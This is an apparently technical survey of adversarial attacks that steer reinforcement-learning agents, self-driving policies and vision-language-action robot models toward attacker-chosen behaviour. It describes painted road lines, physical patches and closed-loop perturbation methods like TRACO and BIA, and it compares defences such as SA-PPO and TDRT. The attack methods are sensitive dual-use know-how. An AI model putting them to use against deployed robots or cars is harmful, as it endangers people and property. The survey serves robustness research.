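BIA nearly reached the target policy's return when the victim observed coordinates, but raised the victim's return by only about 0.1 when it observed images. The budget also differed, at 0.3 for coordinates and 3 grey levels out of 255 for images, but this can't fully explain the gap, because PA-AD succeeded on images with the same budget. Effective perturbations therefore existed, but the attacks without access to the victim's weights failed to find them. Like SA-RL, BIA has to learn a change for every pixel. The researchers leave targeted black-box attacks on image-based agents as an open problem.

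The MuJoCo and MiniGrid results all come from recordings that include actions, so only the Meta-World results are evidence that BIA works in the no-box setting.

### Earlier attacks without the weights

Yamabe and colleagues state that all existing behaviour-targeted attacks require white-box access to the victim. This claim is too strong, since the version of CopyCAT that computes masks on proxies worked in Air Raid without the victim's weights. The general approach goes back to the untargeted attacks of Huang and colleagues, whose black-box attacker had access to the training environment but not the victim's weights, and might not know the victim's training algorithm.

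SA-RL is another exception in practice. An attacker can use it to steer a victim without access to the victim's weights, as in the BIA experiments, if the attacker has a reward function for the target behaviour.

BIA's advance is that it needs no access to the victim's weights, no substitute agent and no formula for the target behaviour. It also works on robots with continuous actions, for which CopyCAT's one mask per action is impractical. BIA provides much better evidence for attacks without the victim's weights when the target behaviour conflicts with the victim's own task. CopyCAT's proxy experiment did not test such conflicts.

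### How much interaction training requires

Twenty recordings are enough to define the target, but the attacker must also run the victim under attack for a long time. Yamabe and colleagues report training times on one H100 graphics processor but not the number of environment steps. BIA took 6.2 hours with actions in the recordings and 6.1 without, compared with 4.3 for SA-RL and 3.6 for PA-AD. Training an ordinary victim for 3 million steps took about two hours on the same type of processor. At that rate, 6.2 hours would cover about 9 million steps. The actual number is probably lower, because BIA also spends time training the discriminator, but it could still be in the millions.

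This is practical in a simulator, but a real robot that makes ten decisions a second would need about 28 hours for every million steps, and trying 30 combinations of learning rates would multiply the total. The robot would also behave erratically for much of this time, and its owner would probably notice.

An attacker would therefore probably train the adversarial policy against a copy of the victim in a simulator, then use it on the real one. The experiments do not test whether the attack still works after this transfer. An attacker who can run a copy on their own computer often has its weights too, unless the manufacturer encrypts them or keeps the network on a remote server. BIA's limited need for access matters most when the attacker can run the victim but cannot read its weights, as with a robot that anyone can buy but whose software is locked.

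After training, BIA needs only one pass through the adversarial network for each observation and doesn't need a target policy or recordings. PGD needs no training but took 37 seconds per episode. At that rate, BIA uses less total computing time than PGD only after about 600 attacked episodes. If the developers retrain the victim, the attacker may have to train the adversarial policy again.

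## Driving and robot policies that see through cameras

In most attacks described so far, the attacker edits the victim's input directly and can change the edit at every step. Someone who paints lines on a road or leaves a printed picture on a table has much less control. The attacker makes one pattern in advance, it covers only part of the view, and the victim's movements determine how it looks in each frame.

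### One pattern in many views

If δ is the pattern, the victim observes

õ_t = (1 − m_t) ⊙ o_t + m_t ⊙ w_t(δ),

where ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask m_t is 1 where the pattern appears and 0 elsewhere, and w_t stretches and tilts the pattern to fit the camera's viewpoint. Both depend on where the camera is, and so on all of the victim's earlier actions. A square sign 20 metres ahead covers about a sixteenth of the area it will cover at 5 metres, so it may have little influence when the victim first sees it. Shadows, glare and printing also change the colours, which means that a real pattern can't rely on exact pixel values.

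A successful attack also changes the images that follow. If the pattern makes a car turn slightly, the next frame shows the road from a new angle, and the victim may steer back. An attacker who computes a new perturbation at every step can adjust, but a fixed pattern has to work on all the views it leads to.

A painted pattern is part of the environment, so strictly speaking it isn't an observation perturbation, but in practice it works like one because paint doesn't affect how the car moves. The attack budget usually limits the painted area, and the attacker can often use any colour within it.

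Tests differ in how closely they reproduce these conditions. A digital test edits the image after the camera or simulator has produced it. Most digital tests take place in a simulator, because the victim needs an environment to act in. A simulator can instead draw the pattern as an object in the scene, with the correct perspective. A physical test uses a real robot.

### Choosing a car's route or end point

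In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) added black lines to the road surface in CARLA, a driving simulator. The main model they attacked had learned by imitating human drivers instead of by reinforcement learning, but a policy trained by either method is a fixed function. At junctions, the model also receives a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

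To get a target, the researchers changed the command for one run and recorded the steering angles. They then restored the original command and searched for lines that brought the steering as close as possible to the recording. They used Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradients and uses the results of earlier simulator runs to choose which lines to try next. An attempt succeeded only if the car took the attacker's route without a collision or any other infraction.

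| Commanded route | Attacker's route | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight | 25.9% |
| Left | Straight | 23.7% |
| Straight | Right | 14.8% |
| Left | Right | 14.3% |
| Right | Left | 1.4% |
| Straight | Left | 0% |

These percentages appear to be calculated over all the patterns tried during the search. An attacker needs only one that works, so a low percentage does not mean the car is safe. Boloor and colleagues do not report how reliably the best pattern works from slightly different starting positions, or how often randomly placed lines divert the car.

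The researchers also searched for patterns that would make the car crash. On a straight road, a car that swerved and then steered back had nearly the same total steering angle as an undisturbed car, so a search based on that total could not identify promising patterns. The researchers attribute the car's recovery to training from randomly shifted starting positions. Using the sum of absolute differences from normal steering instead raised the share of search runs that ended in a collision from 9.5% to 95.2% on right-hand bends, but the share reached only 7.5% on straight roads.

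To find out why one attack worked, the researchers traced the network's strongest activations back to the image. On a normal right-hand bend, these came mainly from the yellow centre line. With the attack, they came from the painted lines and resembled the activations on a left-hand bend, where the kerb is prominent. The network probably responded to the lines as it would to a kerb. If most successful patterns work like this, an attacker can most easily cause behaviour that the victim already produces in response to a visual cue.

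Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, let the attacker choose an end state instead of a route. They used CarRacing, a simple simulator that shows the car from above, and a victim trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker places one patterned rectangle on the ground, 25 by 30 pixels in size, and supplies a picture of the scene with the car where it should end up. The search minimises

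Σ_t ‖o_t − o_target‖², summed over 25 time steps.

Like the enchanting attack of Lin and colleagues, this attack uses a picture as the target, but the attacker cannot replan when the car strays. The researchers trained a network to predict the next image from the current image and action. They then improved the pattern using gradients through both this network and the victim's network, so the attack requires the victim's weights.

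On a straight road and on bends in both directions, the car reached the target location but did not face the right way. In the straight-road test, the target picture showed the car completely off the road, but the attacked car only partly left the road. Random patterns had little effect on the car's path.

The published scores measure how far the car's actions departed from normal, not how close it came to the target. On the straight road, the departure was 0.126 with the computed pattern and 0.064 with random ones. On the right-hand bend, the departures were 0.062 and 0.046, a small difference.

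Moving the rectangle partly out of the car's view also weakened the attack. Extending the attack from 25 to 30 steps slightly increased the average distance from the target picture, because the rectangle left the view before the end.

This setting favours the attacker because the view from above removes most changes of perspective and the published algorithm restarts from the same scene in every round. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can steer a known car on a known stretch of road, but not that the pattern would work elsewhere.

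### Keeping a robot from its goal

An attacker can also add the same perturbation to every frame. In *Consistent Attack*, Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022) did this digitally to agents that navigate to a given point in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. They suggest that a sticker on the sensor could have the same effect, but they did not test one.

Their attack minimises the agent's return J. The gradient with respect to the perturbation δ is

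∇J = E[Q_δ(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s + δ)] / (1 − γ),

averaged over the states that the attacked agent reaches and the actions it takes there. Q_δ is the expected return if δ stays in place. An ordinary universal perturbation, by contrast, comes from frames of normal behaviour, all with equal weight. To follow this gradient, the attacker has to run the agent again after each update, because a new δ leads it to different places.

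The researchers also tested a simpler version that only needs to know whether the agent reached its goal. Using five episodes to compute each perturbation, they obtained these success rates for an agent with a depth camera:

| Buildings | No attack | Ordinary universal perturbation | Version using goal arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat test set | 93% | 48% | 49% |
| Gibson | 92% | 44% | 5% |
| Matterport3D | 80% | 4% | 1% |

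Ying and colleagues write that the reward-minimisation attack can lead the agent far from its goal, but the attacker does not choose where the agent ends up.

A behaviour-targeted version could use the same formula with a reward for reaching the attacker's chosen place, and change δ to increase the return. It would be harder to start, because if the agent never reaches that place, every reward is zero and so is the estimated gradient. An attack that stops the agent from reaching its own goal is easier to start, because an unattacked agent reaches that goal in most episodes, so the first few runs already show which actions to discourage.

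### Five kinds of imitation policy

Robot arms often learn by behavioural cloning. Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, attacked five types of cloned policy in simulators, using digital perturbations of up to 16/256 of the brightness range:

- vanilla BC, which maps each observation directly to an action;
- LSTM-GMM, which has a memory and outputs a mixture of possible actions;
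- implicit behaviour cloning (IBC), which scores many candidate actions and picks the best;
- Diffusion Policy, which refines random noise into a block of actions;
- VQ-BET, a transformer that predicts actions with the help of a learned codebook.

The table gives results for two tasks, lifting a cube (Lift) and pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T). A score of 1 is perfect. In each cell, the first number is the score with random noise, and the second is the score with a universal perturbation computed on the same policy. The range covers the scores with perturbations computed on the other four policies.

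| Victim | Lift: noise / own / others' | Push-T: noise / own / others' |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 0.96 / 0.00 / 0.82–1.00 | 0.60 / 0.10 / 0.14–0.27 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.84 / 0.00 / 0.00–0.50 | 0.61 / 0.09 / 0.08–0.14 |
| IBC | 0.80 / 0.64 / 0.72–0.84 | 0.64 / 0.14 / 0.24–0.47 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 / 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.14 / 0.61–0.80 |
| VQ-BET | 0.98 / 0.00 / 0.94–0.98 | 0.55 / 0.08 / 0.17–0.31 |

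Only IBC resisted a perturbation computed on itself, and only on Lift. The size of this effect is uncertain because two other tables in the same paper report higher scores for IBC under attack, 0.85 on Lift and 0.63 on Push-T. Perturbations computed afresh for each frame still cut its Lift score from 0.95 to 0.21. On two harder tasks, IBC almost never succeeded even without an attack, so its resistance can't be measured there.

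Patil and colleagues call Diffusion Policy the most robust of the five policies. This holds for most perturbations computed on other policies, but a perturbation computed on Diffusion Policy itself reduced its score on Lift to zero. Diffusion Policy carries out several actions for each observation, and it was more robust when the researchers increased that number. They suggest that it then receives fewer altered images, so errors have less chance to build up.

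Transfer depended strongly on the task. Perturbations made for other policies substantially harmed only LSTM-GMM on Lift, but harmed all the policies except Diffusion Policy substantially on Push-T. Lift tolerates inaccurate movements, so a transferred perturbation may change the actions without making the task fail.

None of these scores measures how well the attacker controls the robot. The study includes targeted attacks, which try to make the policy output its normal action shifted sideways by a fixed amount. But Patil and colleagues evaluate these attacks, like the others, by task success, and the stated aim is to make the task fail. A robot that moved exactly as the attacker chose would score zero, as would one that moved erratically.

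### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs robot actions. Attacks on these models began with *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), which used patches in digital and physical settings.

Several later attacks aim only to disrupt the task. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a single patch meant to work across time, viewpoints and scenes, optimised for measures such as task loss or deviation from normal actions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, compute a fixed patch from the first part of an episode. The patch lowered success rates in simulation and on real robots.

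Other attacks give the attacker a limited choice. *FreezeVLA* (2025) uses altered images to make the robot stop moving, whatever its instruction. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the attacker chooses which object the robot mishandles by where they place a physical patch, but can't choose what the robot does instead. *AttackVLA* (2025) described steering a VLA model through a long sequence of chosen actions as still "largely unexplored". Its own method plants a trigger during training, so it is not an attack on a fixed policy.

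Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, optimise a natural-looking patch towards an action the attacker specifies. Their black-box version uses only the victim's actions. In the LIBERO simulator, they report an average attack success rate of 86% for this version against the OpenVLA model. But in the same table, the rate is 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. An undisturbed robot is unlikely to take the attacker's action that often, so the measure probably counts failures of the user's task. If so, the 86% shows that the patch strongly disrupts the robot, but not that it makes the robot take the attacker's action.

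The results in the half of that table headed "Physical" also come from LIBERO. The heading refers to patches computed on a model trained with recordings of real robots. In a separate physical test, Han and colleagues placed a printed patch in view of a real Franka arm and report that it produced the target behaviour repeatably.

*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* by Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) sets a stricter test of control over a whole task. Their attack, TRACO, succeeds only if the robot completes the attacker's task while still receiving the user's instruction. For example, a robot told to put an object somewhere might turn on a stove instead. The attacker needs the model's weights and computes one fixed perturbation, covering the whole image or a patch, for each pair of tasks.

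The target policy is the victim itself with a different instruction, much as Boloor and colleagues used a different command. TRACO repeats four steps:

1. Run the robot with the user's instruction and the current perturbation, and record the states it reaches.
2. At selected states, give the model the clean image and the attacker's instruction to find out what it would do.
3. Adjust the perturbation so that the model produces the same output when it receives the altered image and the user's instruction.
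4. Run the robot again, since the new perturbation will lead it to different states.

Earlier attacks took their targets from recordings. Those targets may be useless once the robot drifts from the recorded path, and Yin and colleagues ran into this problem among others. In one scene, three perturbations computed from recordings matched the target actions on the recorded images more closely than TRACO's did, yet all three failed when the robot was operating. A tester who measures action matching only on recorded images could therefore rank the attacks in the wrong order.

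TRACO also has to avoid undoing its own progress, because one perturbation affects every step. A robot that learns to place an object better gains nothing if it no longer grasps it. The attacker compares the position of the robot's hand with a successful run of the target task at a series of checkpoints. The last checkpoint before the robot goes off course is the frontier. The loss is

L = ½(F² + P²),

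where F is the average error at the frontier and P is the average error at the checkpoints before it. Squaring gives the larger error more weight. If F is 3 and P is 1, the gradient of F counts three times as much as the gradient of P.

In LIBERO, Ye and colleagues computed each perturbation on ten layouts of the scene and tested it on those and ten new ones, with five runs per layout. They report that TRACO made existing attacks succeed more often in simulation and also worked on a real robot.

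## Training agents that are harder to steer

Most defences for reinforcement learning agents aim to keep reward high under attack, so they can fail to stop an attack that doesn't lower the reward. For example, if an attacker makes a self-driving car switch to a route that passes a particular shop but earns the same reward, training based only on reward doesn't teach the car to resist.

Yamabe and colleagues express the defender's problem as finding a policy π that minimises

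−J(π) + λ · (max_ν E_{π∘ν}[R_tgt] − E_π[R_tgt]).

J(π) is the agent's expected return without an attack, and R_tgt is a reward for the behaviour the attacker wants. The bracketed term is the attacker's gain, the extra target reward the agent collects when it acts on false observations from the best adversarial policy ν. The constant λ sets how much robustness counts relative to performance. If R_tgt is the negative of the agent's own reward, the attacker's gain equals the agent's loss of reward, which most defences try to limit. For any other target, the defender would have to know R_tgt in advance.

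### What each defence protects

| Defence | How it works | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The agent trains while an attacker perturbs its observations | Reward, against attackers like the one in training |
| Regret-based training | Training shrinks the gap between the returns with and without an attack | Reward, compared with normal operation |
| Certified reward bound | A proof gives a minimum return for all perturbations within the budget | A minimum reward |
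| Policy smoothing | Training penalises changes of action when the observation changes slightly | The agent's choice of action |
| Denoising | A separate model tries to restore the true observation | The agent's input |

In ATLA, the adversarial training method of Zhang and colleagues, the agent and an SA-RL attacker take turns training. The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, so it learns to lower the agent's reward rather than to make the agent follow a particular policy. PA-ATLA uses the PA-AD attacker, which is also trained to lower the agent's reward. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, training attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable, so that the agent stops learning, while weak ones add little robustness.

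Regret-based training also doesn't penalize the car for being steered onto the other route, because its regret is zero on either one. Certified bounds on return don't rule out this steering either. If both routes earn a return of 100, a guarantee that the return stays above 95 holds whichever route the attacker chooses. A proof could in principle limit a particular forbidden behaviour instead, but someone would have to specify that behaviour first.

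WocaR, another method in the comparison below, estimates, without training an attacker, the worst return that one could cause. It also smooths the policy, but mainly in states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. The junction where the car chooses between two equally good routes is not one of those states.

Neither smoothing the whole policy nor denoising depends on the attacker's aim. One denoiser can serve many agents without retraining them, but it has to run before every action. Yamabe and colleagues note that a defender can combine denoising with smoothing.

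### A penalty for changing the action

SA-PPO, a smoothing method from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), adds a penalty to the loss that the PPO algorithm minimises:

λ · Σ_s max_{ŝ in B(s)} D_KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ)).

The penalty adds up, over the states in a training batch, the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that any false state ŝ within the budget can cause. For a Gaussian policy with fixed noise σ, the divergence is ‖μ(s) − μ(ŝ)‖² / 2σ², so the penalty limits how far an attacker can shift the average action.

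If a controller has average torque μ = 2o₁ − o₂ and σ = 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 per reading can shift the average torque by at most 0.3, which gives a penalty of 0.3² / 0.5 = 0.18. Halving both weights reduces the penalty to 0.045, but the controller then responds half as strongly to real changes. A controller that ignored its observations would have no penalty and no one could steer it, but it would be useless for most tasks. Adding noise by increasing σ also lowers the penalty, but it doesn't make the average action harder to shift.

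The methods use convex relaxation to compute bounds on the network's outputs that hold for any perturbation within the budget, because searching for the worst false state at every training step would take too long. The defender has to choose this budget without knowing the attacker's.

Yamabe and colleagues' method, time-discounted robust training (TDRT), multiplies each term by a discount:

λ · Σ_{s_t} γ^t · max_{ŝ in B(s_t)} D_KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | ŝ)),

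where t is the time step at which the agent reached the state s_t. With γ = 0.99, the penalty counts for 37% of its full weight at step 100 and 8% at step 250. The agent doesn't receive t as an input, so the discount affects only its training. The idea is to make the agent steady early in an episode while leaving it freer to react later.

The published listing of TDRT adds this penalty to a quantity that training maximises, which would make the agent more sensitive. A reimplementation has to subtract the penalty instead.

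### Does theory favour the early steps?

TDRT rests on the paper's Theorem 6.1:

((E_{π∘ν}[R_tgt] − E_π[R_tgt]) / √2 R̄)² ≤ Σ_t γ^t / (1 − γ) · E_{s~d_t}[D_KL(π(· | s) ‖ π∘ν(· | s))].

Here d_t is the distribution of states at step t without an attack. In the theorem, R̄ is an upper limit on R_tgt, but the proof needs it to limit negative values of R_tgt as well. The theorem implies that the attacker gains little if false observations barely change the agent's action probabilities in the states the agent visits without an attack. This holds for every target behaviour, so the defender does not have to guess the attacker's aim.

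The paper defines expected return as the ordinary discounted sum of rewards, but its proof uses that sum multiplied by (1 − γ), a weighted average reward per step. With the ordinary sum, the inequality can fail. Suppose an agent chooses once, at the start, between two corridors, and the attacker receives 1 for every step the agent spends in the right-hand one. An attack raises the probability of going right from 0.5 to 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the discounted gain is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the left side is 10² / 2 = 50. The divergence is 0.0204 at the first step and zero afterwards, so the right side is only 2.04. With the average reward, the gain is 0.1, the left side is 0.005 and the inequality holds. For the ordinary return, the limit on the gain has to be 1/(1 − γ) times as large, which is 100 times in this example.

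Even when corrected, the limit is too loose to certify a typical agent. If the divergence is the same at every step and γ = 0.99, it must be below 0.00005 for the theorem to limit the gain to less than R̄. For a Gaussian policy, this means no perturbation may shift the average action by more than 1% of σ. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that TDRT has no certified guarantees.

They also conclude from the theorem that sensitivity early in an episode matters more. That depends partly on how the attacker values different parts of the episode. Early steps can matter more even without discounting, because an early change of action can alter every later state, while a change at the last step alters only one action. If the attacker values all T steps equally, a similar argument gives step t a weight of 1 − t/T. In a 500-step episode, step 250 has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.08 under TDRT's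 discount. If the attacker cares only about the final state, such as whether a window ends up closed, all steps have equal weight.

The steep decline in TDRT's penalty therefore comes from discounting the attacker's gain, which a real attacker does not have to do. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the gain, so an early step's larger weight in that limit does not prove that the step has more influence in a particular task.

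### Seven training methods on a robot arm

Yamabe and colleagues repeated their ten opposite-task tests on agents trained with six defences, using the same attacks as on the undefended PPO agents. The table gives the highest average return that any attack, including random noise, achieved on the attacker's task, so lower numbers mean a more resistant agent. The last row gives the agents' unattacked returns on their own tasks, averaged over the ten tasks.

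| Attacker's task | PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAD (regret) | WocaR | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window close | 4,505 | 4,378 | 4,041 | 4,261 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Window open | 566 | 586 | 671 | 501 | 295 | 272 | 254 |
| Drawer close | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,588 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Drawer open | 1,607 | 1,158 | 954 | 736 | 579 | 403 | 378 |
| Faucet close | 3,409 | 4,108 | 4,012 | 2,235 | 2,829 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
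| Faucet open | 3,031 | 4,383 | 2,832 | 4,254 | 3,012 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Handle press | 4,726 | 4,302 | 3,318 | 2,375 | 3,042 | 1,888 | 4,067 |
| Handle pull | 4,268 | 534 | 512 | 1,086 | 33 | 10 | 30 |
| Door lock | 2,043 | 1,020 | 992 | 712 | 562 | 482 | 487 |
| Door unlock | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,806 | 2,743 | 1,073 | 787 | 712 |
| Average | 3,234 | 2,860 | 2,501 | 2,349 | 1,687 | 765 | 1,500 |
| Average clean return | 4,545 | 4,543 | 4,082 | 4,312 | 3,467 | 3,510 | 4,244 |

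Smoothing clearly works best. Adversarial training helped a lot on the handle-pull task, but agents trained with ATLA were easier to steer than undefended ones on both faucet tasks. Yamabe and colleagues attribute such failures to training against an attacker with a different aim. Agents they trained with RAD, a regret-based method, did not consistently resist steering either, though they had to write their own version of RAD because its code is not public.

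The values above come from the paper's full results, and its summary table gives lower ones in several places. For handle-pull, the summary reports a fall from 4,268 with PPO to 7 with TDRT, while random noise and PGD both reached 30 in the full results, a difference that hardly matters. For handle-press, the summary gives 1,928 for TDRT, but the full results list 4,067 under SA-RL. Unless 4,067 is a misprint, the attacker could steer the TDRT-trained agent nearly as well as an undefended one.

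The attacks had little or no effect beyond that of noise on either window-close or handle-pull, even though their returns were very different (482 and 30). On window-close, noise alone earned 422 from the same TDRT agent.

The seven methods also differ in training time. On the window-close task, three million training steps took 2.2 hours with PPO, 3.8 with SA-PPO, 4.5 with TDRT and about 8 with either kind of adversarial training, which also requires training an attacker.

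Evidence from another kind of attack also favours smoothing. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tests six hardened variants of its victim agents against an attacker who tries to cause safety violations. Smoothing reduced the violations, but adversarial training helped inconsistently. The study also tries to weaken the attack by contaminating the recordings from which the attacker learns, and those results were inconsistent too.

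TDRT also weakened attacks on agents that see images, but did not stop them. In the two small mazes, it lowered the returns under PA-AD from 0.92 and 0.94 to 0.58 and 0.63. These were still above the TDRT agents' returns without an attack, which were 0.43 and 0.44.

### Robustness and clean performance

The drawer-close row shows what smoothing can cost. The victim in this row learned to open a drawer, and the attacker wants it closed. SA-PPO reduced the attack return to 4, but the agent earned only 2,156 on its own task without an attack. The TDRT agent earned 4,237 on its own task, but the attacker could make it close the drawer almost perfectly. Yamabe and colleagues repeated this test with different values of λ:

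| λ | SA-PPO, clean | SA-PPO, best attack | TDRT, clean | TDRT, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4,709 | 4,792 | 4,610 | 4,660 |
| 0.1 | 4,129 | 4,809 | 4,398 | 4,592 |
| 0.2 | 2,183 | 5 | 4,442 | 4,890 |
| 0.3 | 2,156 | 4 | 4,237 | 4,860 |
| 0.5 | 1,952 | 4 | 4,184 | 4,592 |

No setting produced an agent that both opened the drawer well and resisted the attack. When λ rose from 0.1 to 0.2, SA-PPO's clean return fell by almost half and the attack stopped working. Perhaps, with stronger smoothing, the arm no longer responded enough to move the drawer properly in either direction.

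TDRT might need a larger λ here, because its discount reduces the total penalty. If γ is 0.99 and an episode lasts 500 steps, the penalty's average weight is about 0.2. TDRT with λ = 0.5 would then apply about as much total smoothing as SA-PPO with λ = 0.1, which also failed to protect this agent. A run with λ = 1.5 would show whether the discount is the problem.

The paper's main claim for TDRT is a 28.2% average gain in clean return over SA-PPO at λ = 0.3, but part of this gain may also come from smoothing less. Two large gains also pull the average well above the median, which is about 13% over all ten tasks. They were 96.5% for the victim in the drawer-close row, where TDRT provided no protection, and 82.5% for the victim in the door-unlock row.

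It is fairer to compare settings that give similar robustness. Yamabe and colleagues varied λ on four of the ten tasks, and three of them allow such a comparison:

| Attacker's task | SA-PPO: λ, clean, best attack | TDRT: λ, clean, best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Window close | 0.2, 4,218, 472 | 0.3, 4,412, 482 |
| Window open | 0.1, 4,219, 253 | 0.2, 4,403, 253 |
| Drawer open | 0.3, 4,161, 403 | 0.2, 4,843, 394 |

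On these tasks, TDRT offers a better trade-off, with clean returns about 5%, 4% and 16% higher. The first two gains are small enough that another training run could change them. The published spreads measure variation between episodes, not between separately trained agents.

Smoothing does not always reduce performance. The appendix of the paper that introduced SA-PPO reports consistent improvements over the baseline on some tasks, such as the Humanoid robot, based on at least 15 repetitions of each experiment.

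### Training against an attacker with a target

If adversarial training fails because the training attacker has the wrong aim, a defender can change that aim. Bai and colleagues did this with two methods based on RAT, their attack that learns a target behaviour from preferences. RAT-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training a RAT attacker. RAT-WocaR estimates how well an attacker could make the agent follow the target behaviour and trains the agent to keep that estimate low, without collecting extra data for an attacker.

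The table gives average returns over three attacks, RAT, PA-AD and SA-RL. Bai and colleagues treat higher numbers as better, so these are presumably returns on the agents' own tasks.

| Task | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | 545 | 497 | 668 | 607 |
| Door unlock | 385 | 389 | 615 | 559 |
| Faucet open | 522 | 466 | 465 | 1,541 |
| Faucet close | 825 | 538 | 947 | 2,052 |

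RAT-WocaR did better than both older methods on all four tasks, by a large margin on the faucet tasks. RAT-ATLA's gains were smaller, and it did slightly worse than ATLA on faucet-open. Most of these returns are very low compared with the more than 4,000 that a well-trained agent earns on similar tasks. The table doesn't include returns without an attack, so it's unclear whether the agents performed badly because of the attacks or because robust training had already made them worse.

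Return on the agent's own task also cannot show whether a robot's arm is merely shaking or is closing the faucet as the attacker intended. The success rates that Bai and colleagues used for undefended agents would show this. A harder test would target a behaviour that the agent did not face in training, since a defender can rarely predict what an attacker will want.

### False images that look real

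The defences so far assume that the attacker makes only small changes. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, an attack without this limit that generates a whole false image at each attacked step. SHIFT uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Trained on normal play, the model generates a plausible next frame from the previous frames and actions. The attacker adjusts the generation steps so that the image makes the victim choose an action with low value in the true state. A second network, trained on real frames, helps keep the image realistic.

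SHIFT has two versions, both of which aim to reduce the victim's reward. SHIFT-O continues the true sequence of frames but changes something important, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues the false sequence that the victim has already seen, so the car might appear to have passed the crossing before it gets there.

The table gives average scores over ten runs in the Atari game Freeway, with the agent attacked at every step. An undefended agent scores 34.1 when it is not attacked. DP-DQN and DMBP both use diffusion models to recover the true observation, and DP-DQN also uses a cautious policy.

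| Agent | Defence | Under SHIFT-O | Under SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | Smoothing | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | Worst-case estimate and smoothing | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| DP-DQN | Denoising | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP | Denoising | 22.0 | 19.2 |

All four defences helped against SHIFT-O, but under SHIFT-I the DP-DQN agent scored slightly less than the undefended one. None of the defences came close to restoring the normal score. In Pong, where the worst score is −21, SHIFT-I brought all of these agents to −20.6 or below. Ordinary attacks did far less than SHIFT-I against DP-DQN in Freeway. With a limit of 15 grey levels, PGD changed the agent's action at only 3% of steps and left its score at 29.0, while SHIFT-I changed the action at 51% of steps.

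A denoiser estimates the most plausible true image behind the one it receives. This works against added noise, but if the false image is itself a plausible continuation of the game, the denoiser is unlikely to change it much. Smoothing fails because its penalty covers only false observations within the training budget, and an image with the pedestrian removed can lie far outside that budget.

SHIFT's attacker needs a lot of access, including to the true state, the victim's policy and the details of its defences. SHIFT-I also becomes easy to detect if the agent receives even one true observation, such as from a second camera. Sun and colleagues did not try to impose a target policy. An attacker could guide the images towards a chosen action instead of a low-value one, but these results do not show how often that would succeed.

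### Testing a defended agent

A tester should compute new attacks against the defended agent instead of reusing perturbations computed for the undefended version. If the agent has a denoiser, the attack has to include it. Adversarial policies need retraining and retuning for each defended agent, and a low attack return does not show that the agent is safe. Against the SA-PPO agent on window-close, BIA earned a return of 21, while random noise earned 478. Yamabe and colleagues suspect that BIA's training can collapse when the victim is hard to steer. SA-RL often did better against such agents because its reward still showed which changes brought the victim closer to the target. The tester should run several attacks and report the strongest, along with the result for noise. Testing at budgets larger than the one used in training shows how quickly the protection fails.

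Tests should also vary the target behaviour. Yamabe and colleagues tested each agent against one opposite task, but an agent that can't be steered into closing a window may still be steered into stopping halfway or hitting something nearby. For TDRT, a useful test would begin the target behaviour late in the episode, where training applied little smoothing. For defences that protect reward, the tester can choose a behaviour that doesn't lower the agent's reward, like the car's route past the shop.

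Every robustness result should appear alongside the agent's clean performance, preferably for several values of λ and several training runs. SA-PPO's result on drawer-close would look like a perfect defence if the clean return of 2,156 were not reported.
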